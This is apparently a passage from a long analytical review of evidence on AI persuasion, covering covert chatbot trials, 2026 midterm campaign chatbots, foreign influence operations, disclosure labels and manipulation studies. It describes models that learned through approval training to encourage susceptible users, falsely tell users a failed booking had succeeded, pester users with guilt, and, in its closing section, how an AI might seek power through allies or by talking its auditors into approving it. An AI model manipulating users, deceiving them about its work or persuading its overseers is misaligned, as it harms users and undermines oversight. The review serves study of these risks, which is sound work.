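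Whichever of these is true, the predicted effect of such a chatbot on public opinion about that policy is the same. But if covert arguments work well on the few people who hear them, a chatbot could have a much larger effect on subjects its users ask about constantly, such as their health.

Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing people who first raised the policy with the covert chatbot to those who first raised it with the ordinary one. Comparing either group to people who never raised it would mislead, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably care about it more than most.

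The timing also favoured the open conversation because it came at the end. Arguments people read in the first week had seven weeks to fade, and in the British experiments more than half of a conversation's effect disappeared within a month.

Secrecy limits a chatbot too, because it has to make its case in passing and can't present as many facts as the most persuasive chatbots do. If a user asks for help with a tax form and gets three paragraphs against tariffs, they will notice that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. The trial doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot raised the subject itself, or if people openly asked it what to think.

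*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast without any secrecy. A model told to argue for one side changed people's views. When the same model gave information in its usual way, it had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out any effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. A chatbot with a slight political leaning therefore probably doesn't convert people just by answering their questions.

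Eight weeks is much longer than most experiments on AI persuasion, but people may use the same assistant for years. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, the total after a year would be 0.22. Fading would make the total much smaller, but it could be larger if people came to trust the assistant more, since participants in the trial had only just started using theirs.

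### From ability to influence

The people in the trial had agreed to use a chatbot. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to one, keep them talking, and hope the other side doesn't win them back.

Suppose a campaign sends a text message to every voter in a state and 2% of them have a conversation with its chatbot. The conversation moves them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 15% of that shift is left on election day. The average effect on everyone contacted is

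0.02 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.03 points.

These numbers are invented but close to some real ones. In the contest with expert persuaders, for example, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Case | Share who talk | Shift (points) | Share that lasts | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 10 | 15% | 0.03 |
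| The chatbot is twice as persuasive | 2% | 20 | 15% | 0.06 |
| Everyone who talks does so just before voting | 2% | 10 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Ten times as many people talk | 20% | 10 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Everyone talks just before voting | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The last row resembles a survey experiment, in which everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and answers questions about it immediately afterwards. How well the chatbot argues explains none of the gap between 10 points and 0.03.

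A campaign would gain far more from getting more people to talk to its chatbot than from buying a better one. The share of people who talk to it could in principle rise fiftyfold, and the share of the effect that lasts could rise nearly sevenfold. No experiment gives reason to expect a new model to be even seven times as persuasive as current ones.

Opponents reduce the effect further. If a rival's chatbot is just as persuasive and reaches half as many people, the net effect in the starting case falls from 0.03 to 0.015 points, and it falls to zero if the rival reaches as many people.

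An average shift of 0.03 points could still decide a very close election. Suppose the state has 6 million voters, and the 120,000 who talk to the chatbot end up 1.5 points closer to its candidate. Suppose also that only a fifth of voters are spread evenly across the middle 60 points of the scale, with the rest near the ends. Then about 600 of the 120,000 would change sides, enough to have reversed the result in Florida in 2000. But in a race that close, the other campaign would probably be sending texts too.

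### The cost of persuading a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance, so the researchers combined two of them with a simulation of real campaigning that included the cost of getting people to receive the message.

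PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes the first experiment. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy. Others talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. The researchers asked participants for their views immediately afterward and again five weeks later.

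According to Simon, persuading a voter cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That is a real saving, but a rival with twice the money could persuade about as many voters without AI.

The cost per person persuaded stays high because a campaign pays to contact many people who never reply. Suppose each contact costs 5 cents, 2% of the people contacted talk to the chatbot, and 5% of those change their minds. The campaign then persuades one in every 1,000 people it contacts, at a cost of $50 each, even if running the chatbot costs nothing. If only 15% of them are still persuaded on election day, the cost rises to about $333 for each person still persuaded. The effects of traditional persuasion also fade, which raises its cost too.

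Even at a low price, the number of voters a campaign can persuade this way is also limited. In a state with 6 million voters, the campaign in this example could text everyone for $300,000 and would persuade 6,000 people. It could text them all again, but the people most willing to talk would already have done so.

### What campaigns tried in 2026

Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi disliked AI and had drafted a proposal to limit new data centres, but he used the chatbots because he wanted voters to feel listened to. Campaigns give the chatbots approved material and use them to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change voters' minds.

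CBS News reports that one firm sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 85 texts. Tadepalli writes that 1.7% of the voters targeted in one campaign responded, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would respond and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour or more.

Tadepalli treats this as a failure. The response rate shows how hard it is to get voters to reply, but it doesn't measure whether the people who replied changed their minds. An hour is a long time to spend with a campaign, even if much of it passed between texts. But the people who stayed may well have been supporters already, in which case the chatbot could have helped get them to vote without persuading them of anything.

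CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns spent more than $187 million showing nearly 300 advertisements made with AI, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Republicans sponsored most of the ads. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won his race, and Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

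Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because a typical campaign advertisement changes vote intentions by less than one point, and a four-point polling error could hide an effect several times that size. The Republicans might have done worse without the AI messages.

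The advertisements also don't test what the chatbot experiments measured, because viewers can't ask a video questions. An AI-generated video is an ordinary advertisement that was cheaper to make. Many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, and CNA reports that voters may have found them manipulative.

### Influence operations without an audience

Foreign governments have tried AI persuasion too, with little sign of success. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to produce propaganda. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

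The operations that researchers found before the midterms had the same problem. CNA reports that three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention on X from their own circles. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts from over 50 fake accounts and used more than 1,000 automated accounts to spread them. An operation linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States.

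These groups had enough posts but too few readers. Automation makes posts easier to write, but a stranger's account with no followers has little chance of attracting readers. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, says small operations have more effect if influencers or politicians share their material. People did read the AI comments in the covert Reddit experiment, but those comments appeared on a forum where people had asked strangers to argue with them.

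### Voters who start the conversation

Some voters go to a chatbot with their own questions, so a campaign doesn't have to find them. How many do so is uncertain. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

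Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports on a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week, conducted in October 2026 in 35 states with Senate races. When participants used a chatbot to learn about the election, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. When users asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok recommended someone with any regularity, in 14% of conversations.

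The Princeton researchers got a very different result when they tested ChatGPT. In the last days before the election, they had 160 people send it questions from their own accounts, such as whom to vote for if they cared most about the cost of living. It gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. The Yale participants could explain their views at length and ask follow-up questions, which may have led to recommendations that a single question did not.

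The answers could still have been politically slanted, so the Princeton team compared ChatGPT's answers with and without its memory of the user's earlier conversations. Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Such a slant is more likely to confirm people's views than to change them, much as newspapers and radio confirmed the views of most of the Ohio voters Lazarsfeld studied.

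A week after the election, the researchers asked 167 people to repeat the test with questions about whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. Most of those 34 answers favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into it, but none did afterwards. The researchers don't establish why, but the change shows how quickly the advice that millions of people receive can shift.

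Campaigns have noticed that chatbots answer questions about their candidates. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a tool that tracks these answers for them. A candidate for the board of a transit district near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the office as real. He put his profile on Ballotpedia, an election website, and got his opponents to do the same so that the site would list the race. A candidate who influences what a chatbot reads about an obscure race may reach voters who would never answer a campaign text.

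Chatbots can also affect votes without changing anyone's mind, by giving wrong information about how to vote. In October 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 5.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real ones, so someone who relied on them could lose their vote. Anthropic objected that part of the research may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, but the researchers said they had got comparable results from the ordinary website.

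### Has AI persuasion changed any votes?

No analysis published in the month after the midterms seems to have measured an effect of AI persuasion on votes. The earlier election experiments asked people how they intended to vote. David Rand, who worked on them, told AFP that intentions are not the same as votes (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

Tadepalli thinks AI persuasion is largely missing from ordinary life because experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, and people willing to take part may not hold their views very strongly. The AI can also write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Simon similarly argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters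 in either direction* (2026) reports that Rand also thinks it is difficult to get people to engage with a chatbot.

This is a good explanation of why campaigns and foreign governments have struggled. It applies less well to the companies that run popular chatbots, because their users give them attention every day. Kalla's trial is the best evidence about those companies, and it suggests that attention isn't enough to persuade users who want to talk about something else.

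One reply to Tadepalli is that nobody would know if AI persuasion were working. Anyone can count the replies to a fake account's posts, so the failure of public operations is well documented, but chatbot conversations are private and only the company can see them all. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, adds that some attempts to sway the midterms may come to light much later, and that targeted people have a reason to keep quiet.

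The weight this reply deserves depends on the size of the effect. If chatbots had moved a tenth of the electorate from one party to the other, polls and election results would probably have shown something strange. Neither they nor a simple experiment could reveal an effect of 0.03 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment comparing people a campaign texted with people it didn't would need about 7 million people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

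A better experiment would compare only people who reply. The campaign would randomly assign voters to one of two chatbots that send the same first message. One would then try to persuade the people who reply, and the other would talk to them about something neutral. If the persuasive chatbot has a 1.5-point effect on election day, about 2,800 people who reply would be enough for each group. At a response rate of 2%, the campaign would have to text 140,000 voters per group, which a firm that sends 3 million texts could easily do.

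The researchers would still have to ask people how they voted, because ballots are secret, but they could check whether people voted, because American states keep public records of that. Until a campaign runs such a test, the small response rates and the covert trial give us better reason than the lack of visible damage to doubt that AI changed many votes.

### Labels and warnings

Governments have mostly tried to limit AI persuasion by requiring labels, as the European Union's AI Act does. But CBS News reports that most American states don't require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is writing their texts.

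Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to do little to change how persuasive it is. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing drugs or paying college athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the labels can't explain the result.

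In everyday reading, many people may not notice a label saying that AI wrote a text. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* describes a German experiment with short texts about nutrition, some of which carried a note that ChatGPT had written them. Of the people who read a text with the note, 59% later said that the text had given no source.

Labels that reveal a motive have not worked much better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, marking products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce a shopping chatbot's ability to sell them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not make it detectably less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching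 people about AI did help, so some kinds of preparation may work where a simple notice does not.

All these experiments tested people who were already reading the message or talking to the chatbot. A label might have a larger effect earlier, when people decide whether to reply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them. It reports a penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. People's answers about an imagined message may not predict whether they would reply to a real one. But if honest disclosure cut the response rate from 2% to 1%, it would halve the campaign's influence even if the chatbot stayed just as persuasive to those who replied.

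Giving people a reason to distrust the chatbot is a better way to make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. One group also saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

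Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (plausible range 16 to 40%). With that warning, 22.1% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% without one. People who had read the stronger warning also wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more.

The warning may have reduced the effect by more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so some of the change may have come from people answering slightly differently when asked a second time. If that accounts for 0.2 points in each group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 point without the warning and 0.66 with it. That is a reduction of 34%, which still leaves most of the effect.

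Politicians can warn that any chatbot is biased, whether or not it is. Such warnings make the other side's AI easier to resist, but they also make people less likely to correct their mistakes. ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, and the people who heard that it was biased were more likely to keep believing something false.

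## Can AI steer decisions without giving reasons?

Warning people that a chatbot is biased helps them resist its arguments. But a supermarket can sell more chocolate by putting it next to the till, without giving shoppers any argument to resist. Software can influence people similarly through what it rewards, which posts it shows first or which facts it includes in a summary. The covert eight-week trial tested hidden arguments, so its small effect doesn't rule out a larger effect from these other methods.

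### A program that learned to steer players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to influence people's choices in a simple game. On each of 100 turns, the player picks the left or the right square and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each turn, the program decides which squares will pay, aiming to get the player to pick one of them, say the left, as often as possible. It has to put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't make the left one pay more often.

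The researchers first trained a model on the choices of 484 people who had played without the program, until it could predict a player's next choice. The program then practised against this model, which was much faster than practising on people. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares hold the same number of rewards.

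In simulations, the program rewarded the left square repeatedly until the player settled on it, then placed the right square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. If the player began switching to the right square, the program briefly rewarded the left one more often. It used only the player's past choices, not hidden signals such as heart rate.

The players were choosing sensibly, since someone who tries both squares and finds that the left one gives rewards should keep choosing it. The program misled them by controlling what they saw, and thinking harder would have helped little unless they suspected this.

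The 70% doesn't show how much the training contributed, because the researchers didn't compare the program with a schedule designed by hand. Anyone might guess that it helps to reward the left square early and save the right one's rewards for later.

In another of their games, players could invest up to 20 units with the program in each of ten rounds. Each investment tripled, and the program chose how much to pay back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first to win players' trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to be fair narrowed the gap between its earnings and the player's, so the method works for good aims as well as bad ones.

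These games differ greatly from ordinary life. The players had no reason to prefer either square, and each choice could earn them only a cent. The program controlled every outcome, whereas a shopping app has to compete with other shops, friends' advice and customers' existing tastes. The program also received immediate feedback on whether it had succeeded, which a political campaign can't get.

The closest real equivalents are probably games and apps that give users points or discounts and record how each one responds. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of two of the experiments, proposes a way to check whether such a system is covertly steering its users, and describes it as the first such method that auditors could use in practice.

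### What training on approval can teach

A chatbot might also learn to steer people without anyone intending it. Companies can train chatbots on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, and users may like a reply that harms them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which had already had safety training, to give more of the replies that users approved of. Another language model played the users. In one setting, these simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the susceptible ones approved when it encouraged them to give in.

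When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice. To see why training would favour this, suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while 20% of susceptible users approve of sound advice and 95% approve of encouragement. The chatbot would then get the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users.

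| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.7% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 90.1% |

Treating the two groups differently raises approval by only 1.5 percentage points, but training can teach the chatbot to do this even for a small gain if it can tell the users apart. In the experiment, users' descriptions of themselves made this possible by implying that they were gullible or dependent. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say this.

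This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen conversations would find, on average, only two with susceptible users.

Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to change its behaviour. Another chatbot, used for booking travel, learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When the researchers used a second model to filter out training conversations it judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

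The researchers set the share of susceptible users at 2% and decided how those users would react. The study therefore shows what training can do if such people exist and a chatbot can recognise them, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues note that repeating it with real people would be expensive and ethically difficult.

### Signs of this in real users

No study described here has trained a chatbot on real people's approval and then checked whether it singles out susceptible users, but several have tested parts of the process.

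According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's data on which replies people preferred found that agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of preference. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A model trained on such choices would learn to agree. But some researchers have found sycophancy in models before this training, so people's approval may be only part of the cause.

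*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 47,000 turns of real conversations for differences in how chatbots treat people. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of users who were more depressed, anxious and lonely. Replika, a companion chatbot, gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it.

These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers could not see how the companies had trained the chatbots. A chatbot may also ask a distressed person fewer questions without exploiting them. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 became more likely to set boundaries or refer users to outside help when those users described inner distress. One would not expect this from a model that had learned to keep vulnerable people talking.

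Companies may also train chatbots to hold people's attention, but people can keep talking without getting what they want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a companion chatbot responded to people's goodbyes with one of five kinds of manipulative message, such as a hint that they would miss something. All five kept people engaged for longer than in the control group, but not because people enjoyed them. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. If a company counted those extra messages as a success, it would be training its chatbot to pester people.

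Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* reports a similar problem over longer periods. In studies by the AI Security Institute, people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may therefore favour features that harm users later.

### Choosing what people see

A chatbot can also influence people through the facts it picks and how it words them. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Both groups then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.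 The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

The ordinary summaries left readers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia did. That is a tenth of a point on the study's scale, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes the effect sound larger than it was.

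The comparison also can't show which source was slanted, because Wikipedia may be slanted itself. The study covered only two events and one model, and participants answered questions right after reading the summaries. In the earlier experiment on political information, a model answering in its usual way had no detectable effect, so ordinary answers may influence people on some subjects but not others.

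Deliberate framing had a larger effect. The liberal summaries moved readers by 0.28 standard deviations, with about the same effect on conservatives as on liberals. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Either slant would be hard for a reader to notice, because every statement was true and the reader would have to already know what had been left out.

Social media companies make similar choices about which posts to show. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on X in 2023 with 4,965 active American users. For seven weeks, some saw posts ranked by X's algorithm and others saw them in chronological order. Switching to the algorithm made people use X more and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans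 emphasise, according to Particle.news's *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram switched off the algorithm and found no effect on political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had influenced people before it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm also changed which accounts people followed, and they would keep seeing those accounts in a chronological feed.

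This may be why the effect persisted. People gradually forget a chatbot's argument, but someone who has started following a political activist sees new arguments every day. The algorithm therefore still works partly through reasons, by selecting who offers them, and users can't easily inspect that selection.

The experiment doesn't show that X meant to change anyone's opinions, since an algorithm designed only to hold people's attention could have the same effect. But people can also rank posts with a political aim. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reordered the feeds of consenting users, mostly with methods designed to reduce political polarisation.

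### Manipulative tactics and their effects

A chatbot that flatters, frightens or shames people may or may not change what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured the tactics and their effects separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants made decisions about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier of two funds. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, and told another to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

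To measure what they call propensity, the researchers had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies by the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies by the other version. They measured efficacy by recording changes in people's beliefs and whether people then did things like sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

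The two measures often didn't match. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. The manipulative version had an advantage on some measures in the other experiments. It was better at strengthening people's existing views in the investment experiment and at reversing them in the health experiment.

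Some tactics may backfire. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, perhaps because the appeals put them off, or because the model used them mainly on people who were already resisting. The model was more persuasive when it disparaged a group of people, though this is also only a correlation.

A developer that tests for manipulation only by counting manipulative tactics could therefore pass a model that steers people effectively without them. Counting only how many people change their minds would also classify honest persuasion as manipulation.

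However, the experiments don't fully separate the two, because both versions of the model hid their goals. Adding a version that openly stated its goal would show how much the secrecy contributed. Akbulut and colleagues also used fictitious funds and supplements, and did not study companionship or romance, where people might be easier to exploit. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison, so results from one country may not hold in another.

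### Delusions and attachment

The most severe effects have come from ordinary use. Chu and colleagues cite clinical reports of people who needed psychiatric hospital treatment for delusions associated with AI. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones.

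Because the researchers studied people who already had delusions, their analysis can't show how common such cases are or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But chatbots plausibly make some people worse. If someone tells a friend every night that they have been chosen to save the world, the friend will eventually object, while a chatbot may go on agreeing for months. Even if a chatbot with 500 million users harmed only one in 10,000 of them, it would harm 50,000 people.

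That would be a serious public health problem, but it wouldn't give anyone control over those people. A chatbot that tells one man his neighbours are spying on him and another that he has overturned physics may harm them both, but each started with his own idea. A campaign or a machine seeking power would need to move many people in a direction it chose.

Attachment would be easier to use for a purpose. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulation of a common fraud in which the scammer befriends someone before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. Here, someone had chosen the goal in advance. But it is much easier to comply with a request in a simulation than to hand over one's savings.

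To use people's vulnerability for its own ends, a system would have to recognise susceptible people, win their trust and get them to make a significant sacrifice that it had chosen. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recognise susceptible simulated users, and the scam experiment is some evidence that a system can win people's trust. No study described here has shown a system doing all three with real people.

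Developers can also make chatbots less likely to reinforce delusions. RBC-Ukraine reports that the research organisation Transluce tested dozens of chatbots in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. The chatbots reinforced delusions less often than before and almost never encouraged suicide. However, they still complied with some indirect requests related to suicide and often missed veiled signs of distress in long conversations. Transluce plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026 and adapt them to other risks, including political manipulation.

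## Would persuasive AI be enough to gain power?

A system could steer thousands of people's choices without gaining any lasting power over them. A few humans have gained lasting power over whole countries, and people who think a persuasive AI could do the same often cite them as proof.

### The argument from dictators

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to the view that there is an "efficient market for power". In an efficient stock market, nobody finds obvious bargains because other buyers have already taken them. Similarly, if there were an easy way to take over a country, someone would have used it and others would have learned to block it. A society under attack also notices and adapts, which a computer usually doesn't.

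The essay's answer is that people have taken over countries anyway, so it must be possible. An AI could choose a human ally and help that person use the methods of earlier dictators. Those dictators never controlled everything, but they could order people to build factories and weapons. The essay argues that this would be enough for an AI to reach the point where it no longer needed people.

The dictators may just have been lucky. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the revolution. The tsar fell within two months, and Lenin's party seized the capital in November. But an AI could also wait for a crisis, or help to cause one. It could support many allies at once and then put more effort into those who made progress.

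Supporting many allies helps an AI less if they all need the same event to succeed. Suppose an AI has 1,000 allies and each has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose instead that nobody can succeed without a crisis, that the chance of a crisis is one in five each decade, and that each ally has a one in 200 chance if a crisis comes. Each ally's overall chance in that decade is still one in 1,000, but the AI's chance is only about 20%, and adding allies can't raise it above the chance of a crisis. Waiting longer can, because the chance of at least one crisis in five decades is 67%.

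A thousand allies are also hard to hide. If each had a 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. The AI could avoid this by telling them nothing about its plans, but it is harder to direct people who don't know what they are working towards.

Recruiting devoted followers is also slow. The essay concedes that adults are hard to convert and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and adoption by those in power. It suggests that an AI could influence children instead, which would take decades.

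Finally, an ally who gains power may stop obeying. Franz von Papen became Hitler's vice-chancellor expecting to control him, but was under house arrest 17 months later. The essay expects AI surveillance to help future dictators control their subordinates. That surveillance would help the AI control the dictator only if he couldn't replace the AI with another system.

### How persuasive would it have to be?

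The table separates some levels of persuasive ability, from selling cars to controlling people like puppets.

| Ability | What the AI could do | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good salesman | Persuade people who are open to the idea | Yes, both humans and chatbots |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | A few humans, in unusual circumstances |
| A million charismatic leaders | Do the same in private with each person, towards one goal | No |
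| Hypnotist | Get people to act far out of character | Only partly, and with willing subjects |
| Puppeteer | Make anyone do anything | No |

The argument from dictators needs only the second ability, but charismatic leadership may not work everywhere. Rasputin had great influence over Russia's last tsar and his wife until noblemen who resented it murdered him. He gained that influence largely because the couple believed he could help their haemophiliac son. If the boy had been healthy, Rasputin might have remained an obscure holy man. However, an AI with a billion users doesn't need the luck of meeting one desperate family, because it will talk to thousands of them.

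The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that words can ever have the more extreme effects. In a 2023 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way." With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, his claim covers about 10^40 possible messages.

Caplan is probably right about ten words, but an AI could talk to someone for years. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that AIs might overwhelm people by numbers even if each was only as capable as a competent human, because software can copy itself much faster than people can raise children. Caplan answered that machines already outnumber him, which doesn't worry him because people built them to be useful. He would worry more about machines that had their own goals and that nobody could switch off.

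Intelligence also achieves less when an AI has few ways to act. A chess program that is better than any human will still lose if it starts with few enough pieces. People often persuade each other by offering something in return, and an AI that can only send text can't take an official to dinner or give his daughter a job. But it can offer people help with their work, which they may value more than a dinner.

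Tailoring might not add much to this. If people fall into only about a hundred types in how they respond to persuasion, an AI that knew someone's type would gain little from knowing anything else about them. There may be even fewer types, as suggested by the advertising experiment in which targeting people by one characteristic worked as well as targeting them by four. The better argument for AI's potential is that it could talk to everyone, whereas no human leader has had time to talk to more than a tiny share of his followers.

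### Moving the public slightly

An AI could slightly shift the opinions of a whole population, win over a few powerful people, or become an adviser whom people choose to follow. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first of these. The survey experiments, the covert trial and the record of election campaigns show that slight shifts in opinion are possible, but they fade and are hard to achieve outside a study.

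A small shift in votes can decide a close election, but only between the candidates on the ballot. An AI that wanted something both parties opposed would gain little by choosing which of them won.

An AI could instead try to change what people want. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that it could do this openly, by promoting its values in writing, videos and social media. It might prefer this to gambling on total control. For example, if an AI cared only about how much of the future reflected its values, it would prefer a guaranteed 5% of the future to a 1% chance of all of it.

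However, people can reject values they find unattractive. An eloquent AI might persuade many people to care more about animals, because most people already care about them a little. It would have much more trouble persuading them to turn the Earth into paperclips, especially while others were promoting values that people like better.

### Winning over a few powerful people

Some decisions, like the one to make Hitler chancellor, depend on very few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that an AI would target the heads of AI companies first, because their models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to huge numbers of people. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the people who audit AI systems. An AI that could talk its auditors into approving it might not need to persuade anyone else for some time.

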